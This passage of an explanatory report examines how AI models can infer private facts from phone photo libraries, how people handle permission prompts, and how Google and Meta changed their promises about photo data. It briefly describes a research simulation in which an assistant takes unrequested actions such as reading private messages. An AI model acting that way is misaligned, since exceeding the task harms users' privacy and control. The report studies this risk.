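An illustrative calculation shows why the number of photos needed to reveal a fact matters. Suppose a library has 733 photos, the average in the synthetic albums, and the owner gives an app access to 100 of them, chosen at random.

Take a fact that needs four particular photos, the median in the audit of real albums. The chance that the first of the four is in the selection is 100 in 733. If it is, 99 places remain for the other 732 photos, so the chance for the second is 99 in 732, and so on:

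100/733 × 99/732 × 98/731 × 97/730 ≈ 1/3,000.

Sharing almost a seventh of the library has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of revealing this fact. For an even chance, the owner would have to share about 617 of the 733 photos.

The app misses a person who appears in 22 photos, the median for a face group in the synthetic albums, only if none of those photos is shared. The chance of that is 633/733 × 632/732 × …, continued for 22 factors, or about 4%, so the shared photos include the person about 96% of the time.

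Many facts lie between these two cases. A weekly swimming lesson might appear in 20 photos, any four of which would reveal the habit. The table adds this case and a smaller selection of 12 photos.

| What the app needs | Chance with 12 random photos | Chance with 100 random photos |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photo | 1.6% | 14% |
| Two particular photos | 1 in 4,100 | 1.8% |
| Four particular photos | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 3,000 |
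| Any four of 20 similar photos | 1 in 5,700 | 29% |
| Any one of 22 photos of a person | 31% | 96% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows is the weak point of the argument for limited access. A selection of photos will rarely reveal a fact that depends on four irreplaceable photos, but a large selection has a fair chance of revealing one that the library repeats many times. The audit counted how many photos a fact needed, but not how many other photos could have replaced them. The true chance for a typical fact is therefore higher than 1 in 3,000, by an unknown amount.

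Even a small selection of photos can still include bystanders who appear often in the library. Leo, the friend's son from the earlier example, is in 40 of the owner's 700 photos, so a random selection of 12 would include him about half the time.

### Why people's selections are not random

The reason someone chooses particular photos affects which facts an app can still infer from them. Someone who orders a holiday album selects 100 pictures from the same fortnight. If the four photos that together reveal a fact all come from that holiday, the app probably gets all four. The album would show who travelled together, where they stayed and perhaps that two of them shared a room.

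A selection of photos from one event contains almost nothing about the rest of the year. In the synthetic albums, the evidence for a fact about the owner was spread over almost 12 months on average. A selection from one event reveals less about facts with such spread-out evidence than a random selection does.

Owners also hold back pictures they recognise as sensitive, such as a photo of a doctor's letter, but they are less likely to notice what a photo of a mug, a lanyard or a charity run can reveal.

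Other habits also make the photos people select more revealing than a random sample would be. People send an app a receipt or a form because of the text on it. They like to share pictures of people, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models infer the most from these. Selections also grow over time. An owner who gives a messaging app 12 photos a month has given it more than 100 by the ninth month, and the company may still have them all.

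With full access, the app chooses which photos to use. PRIVA-SEE, for example, took only a few photos from each phone but favoured kinds that were likely to be revealing. The photos in HolmesEye better represent full access than limited access, because someone had picked them for what they revealed. An app that can read 700 photos can look for the ten most revealing ones, whereas an app with limited access gets only the photos the owner wanted to print.

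### Warnings about details that add up

Software could help owners make safer selections by warning them when details that are harmless alone become revealing together. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score that risk. They cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans, though none of the three does so alone.

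Their framework sorts the details in a picture into four levels:

1. Details that identify a person on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number.
2. Details that point to a person with a little outside information, such as a full name, or that are sensitive once someone links them to a person, such as a diagnosis.
3. Details that are harmless alone but help to identify or profile someone in combination, such as age, occupation and clues to location.
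4. Background that is usually harmless, such as furniture or belongings.

A formula turns the number of details at each level of seriousness into a score between 0 and 1. The most serious level present sets the range, and further details raise the score within that range. For example, a picture whose most serious details are at the third level scores between 0.29 and 0.51, however many details it contains.

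This rule makes the scores easy to interpret, but it fits poorly with the idea behind the framework. If enough third-level details can single out one person, they can do the same harm as a name, but the score will not reflect it. The lanyard, the bridge and the company shirts would always rank below a single clear photo of a stranger's face. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that some combinations may be much more dangerous than others at the same level.

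The researchers then asked AI models to rate 6,736 images and compared the ratings with the formula. Without guidance, the models rated the risk too low, Gemini 3 Flash by an average of 0.17 and GPT-5.2 by 0.20, and they put only 40% and 32% of the images in the right level. After the researchers explained the four levels, these shares rose to 70% and 63%. The original ratings may have been off partly because nobody had told the models which scores belonged to which level. But the models recognised the extremes and tended to treat pictures in the middle, where the risk comes from combinations, as almost safe.

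In a further test, the researchers told Gemini to assume that all faces were perfectly anonymised. It then often rated the risk of medical scenes as close to zero, although the setting still revealed something about a patient's health.

The reference ratings are uncertain because AI models labelled the details in the images. People also find it hard to say which harmless details matter. In a check on 65 images, human annotators agreed with one another on 94.5% of second-level details but only 80% of third-level ones.

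The researchers trained a model small enough for local use, and it assigned 63% of the images to the right level, as many as GPT-5.2 with guidance. A phone could therefore run such a checker without sending the photos anywhere. But the framework rates one image at a time, so like VeilLens it would miss the matching lanyards. To catch them, a checker would need to examine the whole selection along with the photos the app had already received.

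### Which facts limited access hides

Limited access still protects people, but how much depends on the kind of fact the photos could reveal. The judgments below assume an ordinary selection of about a dozen photos, and some are much better supported than others.

| Fact | Does a small selection hide it? |
|---|---|
| The contents of a letter or receipt that the owner left out | Yes, unless another selected photo repeats them |
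| An employer that only several photos together reveal | Usually |
| An employer whose name is on the owner's shirt in a selected photo | No |
| A habit or a change in health over a year | Usually, but less so as the selection grows |
| That a close friend or relative exists | Only sometimes |
| That person's name and relationship to the owner | Often, if the selection contains no text |
| Where the owner took a selected outdoor photo | Often not |
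| The owner's sex and approximate age | Not if the owner is clearly visible |

The first row is the most certain because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. The rows about employers and habits rely on an audit of ten people and on calculations with invented albums, so they could change with better data. Models that are better at reading weak clues would also weaken these findings, but only up to a point, because no model can use clues that aren't there.

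Limiting access also reduces the accuracy of guesses more than their number. A company with 12 photos can still ask a model for the owner's income, and many models will answer. The human judges in the video study also guessed every time, and they relied on stereotypes when they had little information. An owner who shares less may therefore get a profile that is just as long but contains more mistakes. That is an improvement if the danger is that somebody learns a secret, but not if an insurer or a lender acts on the profile without checking it.

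## Whether people understand what they are approving

A photo permission prompt protects people only if they can judge what they are allowing. If the app runs AI models, they also need to judge what the models could infer from their photos. Since 2011, researchers have tested how well people understand phone permissions, and people have mostly done badly. But when Radway and colleagues showed participants what software had inferred about them, the participants said they were much less comfortable sharing their photos.

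### From install screens to prompts

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the owner could either accept them all or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined how people used these lists, through an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions allowed.

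Even someone who read the permissions carefully would have learned little about access to their photos. The researchers asked what the camera permission allowed and learned only later that any Android app could view and edit the photo library without permission.

Phones no longer work this way. In 2012, Apple introduced prompts that appear when an app first needs something, and Android followed in 2015. Owners can now refuse one request and still use the app. But the prompts contain less text than the old lists, and one prompt may cover several permissions. For example, approving an Android prompt about making and managing phone calls also let the app read the phone's unique ID. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that only 6.1% of people who read such prompts could correctly identify what the prompts allowed.

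People often tap "Allow" for reasons other than getting rid of the prompt. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded 36,152 real decisions by 1,719 Android users, who each took part for 30 days. The users denied 16.7% of all requests and 12% of requests for storage, the permission that then covered photos. They were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected. Their most common reasons for allowing one were that they wanted a feature (37%), thought the app wouldn't work otherwise (25%) or trusted the developer (23%). Fewer said they just wanted the prompt to go away.

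These reasons are sensible, but they concern the app's features and its maker. Someone who wants a birthday collage has good reason to let a collage app read their photos, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the app might infer a pregnancy from them.

People often come to trust an app before they see a permission prompt. For *From Discovery to Decisions* (2026), Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed 19 Android users in the United States and found that a recommendation from a friend or relative could later override hesitation about a permission. If so, even a much better prompt may come too late to change some decisions.

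People don't keep close track of the permissions they have granted. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. According to Winterhalter, Moreno and colleagues (2025), the study found that participants had low awareness of which permissions their apps currently had. When participants did revoke permissions, they often revoked several within a short time, mainly from apps they rarely used or apps that didn't need the permissions for their main function.

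### How often people choose limited access

In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 81.6% of the phone users surveyed remembered a prompt for photo access from an app they had used frequently in the past year. There seem to be no public data on how many owners choose limited access or the photo picker, why they do so, or how many later switch to full access, though Apple and Google are best placed to measure this.

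The large field studies don't cover selecting photos in the permission prompt, because they ended before Android offered that option. Cao and colleagues studied Android 6 to 10, and Prange and colleagues studied Android 8 to 12.

The closest evidence concerns location. Android 10 let owners share their location only while using an app, and people chose this option for two-thirds of the location permissions they granted on that version. Cao and colleagues also found that, across all permissions, people would have preferred to grant access temporarily in 24% of the cases where they allowed it. Many people, then, will choose a middle option if a phone offers one.

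Photos may be different from location because limiting them takes more work. An owner can restrict location with one tap, and the app usually still does what they want. The iPhone's original photo prompt offered "Select Photos…", "Allow Access to All Photos" and "Don't Allow", according to MacRumors' *iOS 14 Privacy* (2020). An owner who taps "Select Photos…" still has to pick the photos, and may have to pick again whenever they want to use another. Some people probably give up and allow access to everything, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

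It is still unknown how many people get the protection of sharing 12 photos rather than a library of 700. Radway and colleagues could have provided some evidence, since their app worked with as few as ten photos and participants could have given it limited access, but the researchers don't report how many did.

### Approving an AI assistant's requests

Research on consent to AI assistants is newer, and most of it uses imaginary tasks. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data for tasks such as booking travel. In a quarter of these decisions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

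No participant got every decision right, and only 18.7% got at least 90% right. Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. Participants had also indicated which data they thought the tasks required, which helped explain their mistakes. They withheld unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed.

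This suggests that people often overshare because they don't know what the software needs. An owner can probably tell that a torch app doesn't need photos, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant needs the whole photo library to find one number plate. Participants were more protective of some details, and withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time. A weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what each task needed, so a participant who refused to give a passport number for a flight may have been cautious rather than mistaken.

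*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, including reading private messages and bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

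One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Result | Approved each action | Model handled routine actions | Set rules first |
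|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts for out-of-task actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Participants whose private messages the assistant read | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request, and then approved two-thirds of the requests they saw that fell outside the task. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

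The result is a reason for caution about permissions based on purpose, since an owner who answers "ask me each time" hasn't set a limit. But it comes from a short simulation in which participants risked nothing real. Yan also recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, so assignment to groups was not fully random. After a correction for multiple comparisons, that group had a reliably lower blocking rate than the group that approved each action, but not reliably lower than the group with the model. Some participants may also have liked the extra help. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight. None of the 18 actions involved a photo library.

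Technical knowledge may not solve the problem either. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched their AI agents depended on how risky a task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were.

### What PRIVA-SEE told its users

In the studies described so far, people made decisions about data without seeing what software could infer from it. Radway and colleagues showed people these inferences. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave each $15 for a session that lasted 33 minutes on average.

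Participants first rated how comfortable they would be letting a social media app such as Facebook or TikTok use their photos, calendar, contacts and location. They then installed PRIVA-SEE and gave it at least partial access to all four. The app took ten photos from the phone, up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and the phone's current location. A few minutes later, it showed participants five inferences, one at a time. They rated each inference's accuracy and their comfort with it, then read the model's explanation. They then deleted the app and answered the original questions again.

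Participants rated 48.8% of PRIVA-SEE's inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that major data brokers were right about people's age and sex 24.4% of the time. The comparison favors PRIVA-SEE, because the brokers had to answer a set question, while PRIVA-SEE could choose the five most promising inferences about each person. On the other hand, a large company could use many more photos and better models than PRIVA-SEE did.

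About a quarter of the inferences (24.7%) were about location, and many of the others were about subjects people commonly keep private. The table gives examples that participants confirmed.

| Subject | Share of inferences | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 17.4% | The user had applied for food benefits | Calendar |
| Relationships with family, partners or friends | 11.3% | The user's sister-in-law was pregnant | Calendar |
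| Medical conditions | 8.5% | A relative had cancer | Calendar |
| Religion | 4.5% | The user or someone close had ties to the Jewish community | Contacts |
| Mental health | 2.6% | The user or someone close had struggled with OCD | Photo of a conversation |
| Politics | 2.4% | The user had strong ties to the Democratic Party | Contacts |
| Sexual orientation | 1.4% | The user or someone close was LGBTQ+ | Contacts |
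| Reproductive health | 0.3% | The user might be preparing for a baby | Photos of an ultrasound and a website |

Many inferences were, or might have been, about someone other than the person who had installed the app, and those other people had not agreed to take part. The researchers classed 23.9% of inferences as about "the user or someone close to them", 9.6% as about family or a relationship, 2.2% as about a child and 0.8% as about somebody else. Because one inference could fall into several of these groups, their combined share is between 24% and 37%.

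Participants also explained what was wrong with the inaccurate inferences. A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, which fits the evidence that models have difficulty inferring income from pictures. The study also had an unusually large share of low-income participants, whose incomes a model could easily overestimate. In 11.9% of the errors, the inference was true of someone else, such as a husband.

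### Why photos appeared least often

The models cited photos in only 15.1% of their explanations, less often than any other source, and location in 36.3%, more often than any other. The study didn't compare the four sources on equal terms, so this doesn't establish that photos reveal relatively little. PRIVA-SEE could read thousands of contacts and calendar entries but only ten photos. A model also has to interpret a photo, while the subject of a calendar entry is already written down.

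The models could easily guess personal details from location. One inferred that a participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived nearby. The participant confirmed it, but the same reasoning would have been wrong about many of the neighbours.

The explanations also imperfectly reflect how the models reached their conclusions. One explanation cited the user's browser history, which PRIVA-SEE never collected, although a screenshot might have shown part of it.

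The photos that did reveal something were often screenshots or documents. From such images, PRIVA-SEE inferred a car insurance policy number, an overdue electricity bill and an application for Medicare. When an explanation cited screenshots, the inference was accurate 52.9% of the time. Text in pictures again seems to be one of the main things an owner should withhold.

### Comfort with accurate inferences

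People were somewhat or extremely comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, compared with 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Radway and colleagues had thought people might instead find accurate inferences creepy and be relieved by mistakes, as earlier research on advertising suggested.

The participants' comments help explain this. Many accurate inferences were harmless or already public, such as the industry someone worked in. When an accurate inference did make people uncomfortable, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private. Wrong inferences raised a different worry, that someone might act on them. One participant whose income PRIVA-SEE had overestimated didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake, though a few people were pleased to be classed as rich.

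The two ratings were weakly correlated, at 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Participants rated whether they were comfortable with "this inference made by AI", and some may have been judging how well the AI had done rather than whether they wanted a company to know the fact. They also saw the results on their own phones, after researchers had promised to delete everything. They might have felt differently about an accurate inference that reached their employer.

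### How the experience changed people's answers

After seeing the inferences, participants were less comfortable with granting every permission, and comfort fell most for photos. Radway and colleagues estimated the change with a model that compares each person's ratings before and after. It gives the chance of a rating above a chosen point on the five-point scale as

1 / (1 + e^(c − s)),

where c is a cut-off that the model estimates for that point and s is the shift in comfort after using PRIVA-SEE. For photos, the cut-off between neutral and somewhat comfortable was −0.061. Before the study there was no shift, so a typical participant had a 52% chance of being at least somewhat comfortable. Afterwards the shift was −1.132, and the chance fell to 26%. The same calculation for the other permissions gives smaller drops.

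| Permission | At least somewhat comfortable before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

The figures for contacts are the least certain. The model's stated margin of error for that shift is about 50 times smaller than for the others, which suggests a problem with the calculation.

Comfort fell most for photos, the source that the models cited least. This may be because people already expected an app to learn things from their location or calendar, but not from their photos. Photos also started with the highest rating, which left the most room for a drop. Each participant saw inferences from several sources together, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from the photo inferences themselves.

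The change was much larger among people who disliked the inferences they saw. For photos, it was about −1.8 for participants whose comfort with their inferences was one standard deviation below average, and −0.5 for those one standard deviation above. Radway and colleagues also conclude that accurate inferences made the drop larger, but the evidence for photos is weak because the estimated effect of accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

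An optional question at the end asked participants whether they would change how they granted permissions. The researchers counted 52% who said they would and 28% who said they wouldn't. About a quarter of those who wouldn't change said they were already careful. Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share.

### How far to trust the result

The study is good evidence that seeing inferences about themselves changes what people say immediately afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about what they do later, because nobody checked whether the 52% changed their phone settings or how they responded the next time an app requested access to their photos.

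People's behavior often doesn't match what they say about privacy. Cao and colleagues found that about 29% of the participants who described themselves as privacy-sensitive still rarely denied permission requests. These people tended to have a more accurate idea of what apps would ask for, so some of them may have had good reasons to agree. But the finding shows that a low comfort rating doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. Someone can dislike giving a social media app access to their photos and still allow it because they want to post one.

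The participants could also easily guess what interested Radway and colleagues, who acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. A control group would have helped, for instance one that installed a similar app but saw only a list of the data it had read. Without one, we cannot separate the effect of seeing the inferences from the effect of spending half an hour thinking about privacy.

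About half of the eligible people recruited did not agree to take part. Those who refused may have been more worried about their privacy, in which case they might have had less trust to lose. The participants scored about the same as people in earlier research on a standard test of privacy concern, which is reassuring, but they were all willing to give strangers access to their photos for $15.

The study's before-and-after question was about a social media app, which many people already distrust. People might react less strongly to AI photo features in a phone's own gallery, a backup service or an assistant like Gemini.

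### Naming inferences in a prompt

The study suggests that a prompt would influence more decisions if it listed what an app could infer as well as the data it could read. Research by Shen and colleagues gives this some support, finding that messages about an app's negative aspects affected people's decisions more than positive messages did.

The explanations that apps provide today mostly stress the benefits and tend to make people more likely to approve requests. In the 30-day study, people denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. In earlier experiments summarised by Riyadh and colleagues, people accepted about 92% of requests when an explanation appeared just as the app needed the permission, compared with about 74% when the app asked at the start without explaining. Some apps that explain their requests may also be better in other ways, but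 it is clear enough that the few words around a prompt affect people's decisions.

A permission prompt would still be based on far less information than PRIVA-SEE, whose participants read five statements about their own lives and the reasoning behind each. A phone that hadn't analysed the library could only display a general warning, such as "Photos can reveal information about your health." Most people would probably agree and tap "Allow" anyway. The study didn't test general warnings, so it can't show whether one would work.

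Personal previews would be closer to what participants saw. Harmless guesses might reassure people too much, and the results on accuracy suggest that wrong guesses could alarm them. An owner might refuse a harmless backup service because the preview wrongly described them as being in debt. A useful preview would have to show inferences that are both sensitive and correct, and the owner would have to confirm which ones are correct.

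A permission prompt might be most useful if it stated whether the app needs the data at all. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues usually shared unnecessary data when they believed the task required it. A prompt that read "This app can make a collage from the photos you select" would correct that mistake without requiring the phone to infer anything about its owner.

### Whether the effect would last

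No study described here showed people the same kind of warning every day for months, so nobody knows whether the drop in comfort would last if the warnings were repeated, but there are good reasons to expect it to fade. PRIVA-SEE surprised people, and an owner who had read "This app may learn about your health" 40 times would no longer be surprised. The early Android lists appeared before every installation, and most people ignored them.

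Ordinary phone prompts are less frequent than complaints about them suggest. Participants in the 30-day study made about 21 permission decisions each, or roughly two every three days. At that rate, people could still pay some attention to a warning. AI assistants could make prompts more frequent, because they may need permission for individual actions as well as for apps. In Yan's simulation, people who had to approve everything received 18 requests in one imaginary day and spent about eight seconds on each.

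One way to reduce the number of prompts is to have software answer them. Wu and colleagues trained a system to predict people's decisions about sharing data, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Such a system could spare an owner many interruptions, but it would get about one answer in seven wrong. The participants had also often shared more than they needed to, so a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would overshare too.

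Showing inferences rarely, when the owner is already thinking about permissions, might work better. The two-week study by Prange and colleagues found that people tend to revoke several permissions at once. If someone had just removed an old game's access to their contacts, the phone could show them which other apps could read their whole photo library, with one or two examples of what those photos reveal. They could then switch several apps to limited access together. This would reach only people who open their settings, but a warning that appears twice a year is more likely to stay surprising than one that appears every day.

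## Whether limits on use hold after access is granted

Even owners who fully understand a permission can judge only the terms in force when they approve it. A company can later change its promises about photos it already has. Google changed such a promise in October 2026, and anyone can compare the wording because Google publishes old versions of its privacy policy.

### Google's promise about advertising

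Google has promised since 2017 not to show ads based on people's Gmail messages, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*. By November 2024 it was making the same promise about Photos and Drive. The table shows what Google told people about ads based on Photos content, taken from copies of three of its pages.

| Date of the text | Page | Ads based on Photos content |
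|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Advertising safety page | Never |
| 24 June 2026 | Photos help page | Not unless the owner makes Photos data available to a service that supports ads |
| 8 July 2026 | Privacy policy | Never |
| August 2026 | Advertising safety page | Never |
| 1 October 2026 | Privacy policy | Never |
| 16 October 2026 | Privacy policy | Not unless the owner makes Photos data available to a Google service that supports personalised ads |
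| 22 November 2026 | Photos help page | "Never" at the top, with the exception further down |

The exception appeared on the Photos help page nearly four months before Google added it to the privacy policy. During that time, an owner could find opposite answers on the two pages, and the privacy policy, the more authoritative of the two, had the older answer. In August, Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* still contained the promise without the exception.

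The help page may have described something Google was reserving the right to do but hadn't started. Fast Company Middle East asked Google whether it used Personal Intelligence, the option that connects Photos and Gmail to Gemini and Search, to target ads outside Search's AI Mode. Allie Bodack, a spokesperson, replied, "that's not the case today". The article, which was online by late July, pointed out that the reply didn't rule out such ads later.

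*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) compares the two October versions of the policy. Google kept the old sentence about Drive, Gmail and Photos but added a clause beginning "unless you choose to make data from these services available". Google also added that Search may use some of the data people let it access to personalise content, including ads. A more general sentence, which described personalised ads as based on people's interests and activity, now also lists "personalized content from Google services".

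The new version took effect on 16 October. The first press report, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026), appeared a week later, which suggests that Google hadn't publicised the change widely.

### Google's explanation

Google told the technology site Ars Technica that connecting apps is opt-in and that ads would not be based directly on the Gmail inbox or the Photos library. The word "directly" leaves room for ads based on information derived from them. On 1 November, the anoni.net community found a statement on Google's Search help page that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from these sources to personalise results. The page also states, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

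Suppose the owner of the 700 photos connects Photos to Search and asks for ideas for a family weekend. Search infers from the photos that the daughter rides horses and suggests a farm with ponies. Google's wording would allow the company to use that inference to choose an advertisement for riding boots, although no advertising system would have opened a photo of the horse.

Advertisers don't get access to the photo library, and Google still doesn't personalise ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion, race and sexual orientation. But the examples it gives don't include employer, income or a child's hobbies. It is also unclear whether a pram ad prompted by an ultrasound picture would count as based on health.

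The opt-in argument is sound for someone who connects Photos today after reading the new terms, but weaker for someone who connected in March 2026, when Google opened the option to everyone in the United States. That person agreed to more personal search results under a policy that ruled out ads based on Photos. In October the connection gained another use, although the person had not changed any settings.

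In its July policy, Google committed not to reduce people's rights under the policy without their explicit consent, and to ask for consent before using information for a purpose the policy didn't cover. Google could argue that people gave that consent by making the connection. In *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026), the journalist Pankil Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the advertising clause if Google had asked them. As far as the anoni.net community could find, no regulator had publicly taken up the legal question of whether the October change broke the July commitment by 1 November.

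### What opting out does

People can apparently refuse these ads by disconnecting Photos from Search, which Shah and Sood both explain how to do. The setting is under "Connected Content Apps" in the Google account's personalisation settings. Sattelberg seems to contradict them by writing that "you can't opt out with disabling Personal Intelligence", but the sentence makes more sense, and agrees with them, if "with" is a misprint for "without".

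Disconnecting stops these ads, but the owner also loses the personalised answers. People can also turn off personalised ads in Google's ad settings, which presumably covers these ads too.

The reports also disagree about the Gemini app. Shah writes that Google doesn't use data from Gemini for ads, so an owner could disconnect Search and keep asking Gemini about photos. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, warns that sharing anything with Gemini makes it available for ad personalisation. Google's texts support Shah's account for now, because Google lists both Search and Gemini as services that may read Photos but names only Search when it describes ads. However, the exception covers any Google service that supports personalised ads, so Google might not have to change the clause if it brought such ads to Gemini.

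Disconnecting doesn't affect what Search has already saved. Shah found that when the owner disconnects, Google warns that it can still use existing data for ads. The data are in a record called Search Services History, and according to Sood they may remain there even after the owner deletes the original photo. An owner who deleted the picture of the daughter's horse could therefore still get ads for boots until they also deleted the saved history.

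Photos can also enter this history without any connection. If an owner searches a Google Photos picture with Google Lens, the search may become part of the owner's Search history, which Google may use for ads. In May 2026 Google added images and other media to the activity listed in its privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of changes to companies' terms. *Changes to Google Privacy Policies* (Weinstein, 2026) describes a related change, under which Google saves the media people send it unless they have turned off the relevant history setting.

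### Training on what the photos show

Google doesn't directly use the images in a person's Google Photos library to train generative models outside Google Photos. But once the owner has connected Photos to another service, Google may train models on summaries and inferences drawn from the library, and on new images generated from it.

A summary of the beach photo differs greatly from the picture, but a good summary of the doctor's letter might contain the diagnosis, the date and the name of the clinic. Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training on it. Human reviewers also see some of it, including inferences based on the photo library, though normally not the photos themselves. In its April 2026 instructions, Google advised people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want it to use for training. To follow that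 advice, an owner would have to check all 700 photos before connecting the library or leave it unconnected.

Disconnecting doesn't end this use either, because Google can keep training on whatever remains in the search history until the owner deletes it. Deleting the history probably won't remove what a finished model has already learned from it.

### Meta's promises about the camera roll

Meta also attached exceptions to its promises about Facebook's camera roll suggestions, which upload photos from the phone to suggest collages and edits. During the test in mid-2025, a spokesperson told Farfan that the photos "are not used to improve AI models in this test", though Meta might use them to improve the suggestions. The spokesperson gave no on-the-record answer about future training. In the AI terms that people had to accept to use the feature, Meta reserved a much broader right to use personal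 information to improve its AI.

When Meta released the feature in October 2025, it replaced the assurance about the test with a conditional one, saying that it doesn't use camera roll media to improve its AI unless the owner edits them with Meta's AI tools or shares them. The feature is meant for sharing, so an owner who uses it as Meta intends will repeatedly trigger the exception.

Suppose Facebook uploads 200 of the owner's photos and suggests a collage of six from a birthday party. If the owner ignores the suggestion, Meta's promise covers all 200. If the owner posts the collage, the six pictures fall under the exception, though the promise apparently still covers the other 194. If one of the six shows Leo, the friend's son, his parents would have no say in whether Meta could use his picture to improve its AI, and the owner might not realise that posting the collage had allowed this.

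The announcement, as PPC Land quotes it, doesn't distinguish between posting a picture publicly and sending it to one person. Meta also offers the suggestions in Messenger, so it's unclear whether a private message counts as sharing.

Meta's opt-in screen includes the sentence "Your media won't be used for ads targeting". This has no exception, and in that respect it is stronger than Google's current wording. But it refers to media, and Meta also uses information about them, such as dates and the people or objects they show, to prepare its suggestions. There is no evidence that Meta uses this information for ads, but it could remove any doubt by promising not to.

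Owners know least about how long Meta keeps the photos. The opt-in screen gives no deletion date, and Meta refers people to its general privacy policy for information on storage. An owner who turns the feature off gets no further suggestions but still doesn't know when Meta will delete the 200 photos. Meta also checks uploads for what it calls safety and integrity, and the owner can't accept the collages while refusing that check.

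### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare a company's published texts more easily than they can check its behaviour. Google promises to keep an archive of its privacy policy, and reporters used it to find the October exception. Google doesn't make the same promise for its help pages, which often contain the details that matter most to photo owners. Finding the exception in the Photos page from June depended on someone other than Google having saved a copy.

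Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it unacceptable that people needed a journalist to ask Google how Personal Intelligence related to ad targeting. They still had to rely on Google's own statement for the answer.

Researchers could test part of it themselves. They could set up pairs of accounts that are identical except for photos of a horse in one library, connect both libraries to Search, ask the same questions and count the ads for riding equipment. A consistent difference would be good evidence that the photos influenced the ads. But many other things affect which ads appear, so the test would need many accounts. It also couldn't detect an inference that Google had saved but not yet used.

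### How accurate the privacy labels are

App stores also provide information in privacy labels, but developers fill these in themselves. Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, tested the labels of 1,687 iPhone apps. They put known data on test phones, opened each app without using it further, and looked for those data in the network traffic. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share was probably higher, since many apps send more data once someone uses them.

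*See No Evil* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) compared the Google Play labels of 40 popular apps with the developers' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a company's policy may cover many products, while a label describes one app. This reasonable objection makes the 80% figure a poor estimate of how many labels were false. The traffic test is stronger evidence because it compares labels with what apps did.

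Both studies are several years old, and developers may have become more careful since. Neither method would easily catch the collage app that sends its maker the conclusion "probably pregnant". Koch and colleagues could search the traffic for data they had planted, but researchers can't search for a conclusion without knowing what the app will infer and how it will word it. An encoded answer such as "segment 14" would be even harder to recognise.

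### Why access logs leave out the photos

Apple's App Privacy Report, a log kept on the phone, doesn't show which photos an app opened, even though the operating system hands them over. This is because the owner grants access to the library as a single kind of data, and the log records when an app uses that access. An app that opens one photo can therefore leave the same sort of entry as an app that opens 700.

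The system could in principle log each photo an app opens, because the app has to request images from it. But scrolling through a gallery loads hundreds of small previews, and the log would have to distinguish these from photos the app analyzed in detail. The log would also be sensitive. If it showed that an app had opened a picture of a doctor's letter, anyone holding the unlocked phone could learn that the letter existed.

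Owners who use limited access have less need for such a log. If they selected 12 photos, they know the app could have read at most those 12.

A log on the phone can't record when Gemini and Search read the copy of a photo in a Google account, because they do so without involving the phone. The App Privacy Report can list the internet addresses an app has contacted, but it can't show what happened to a photo after the app sent it.

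### Who can change each restraint

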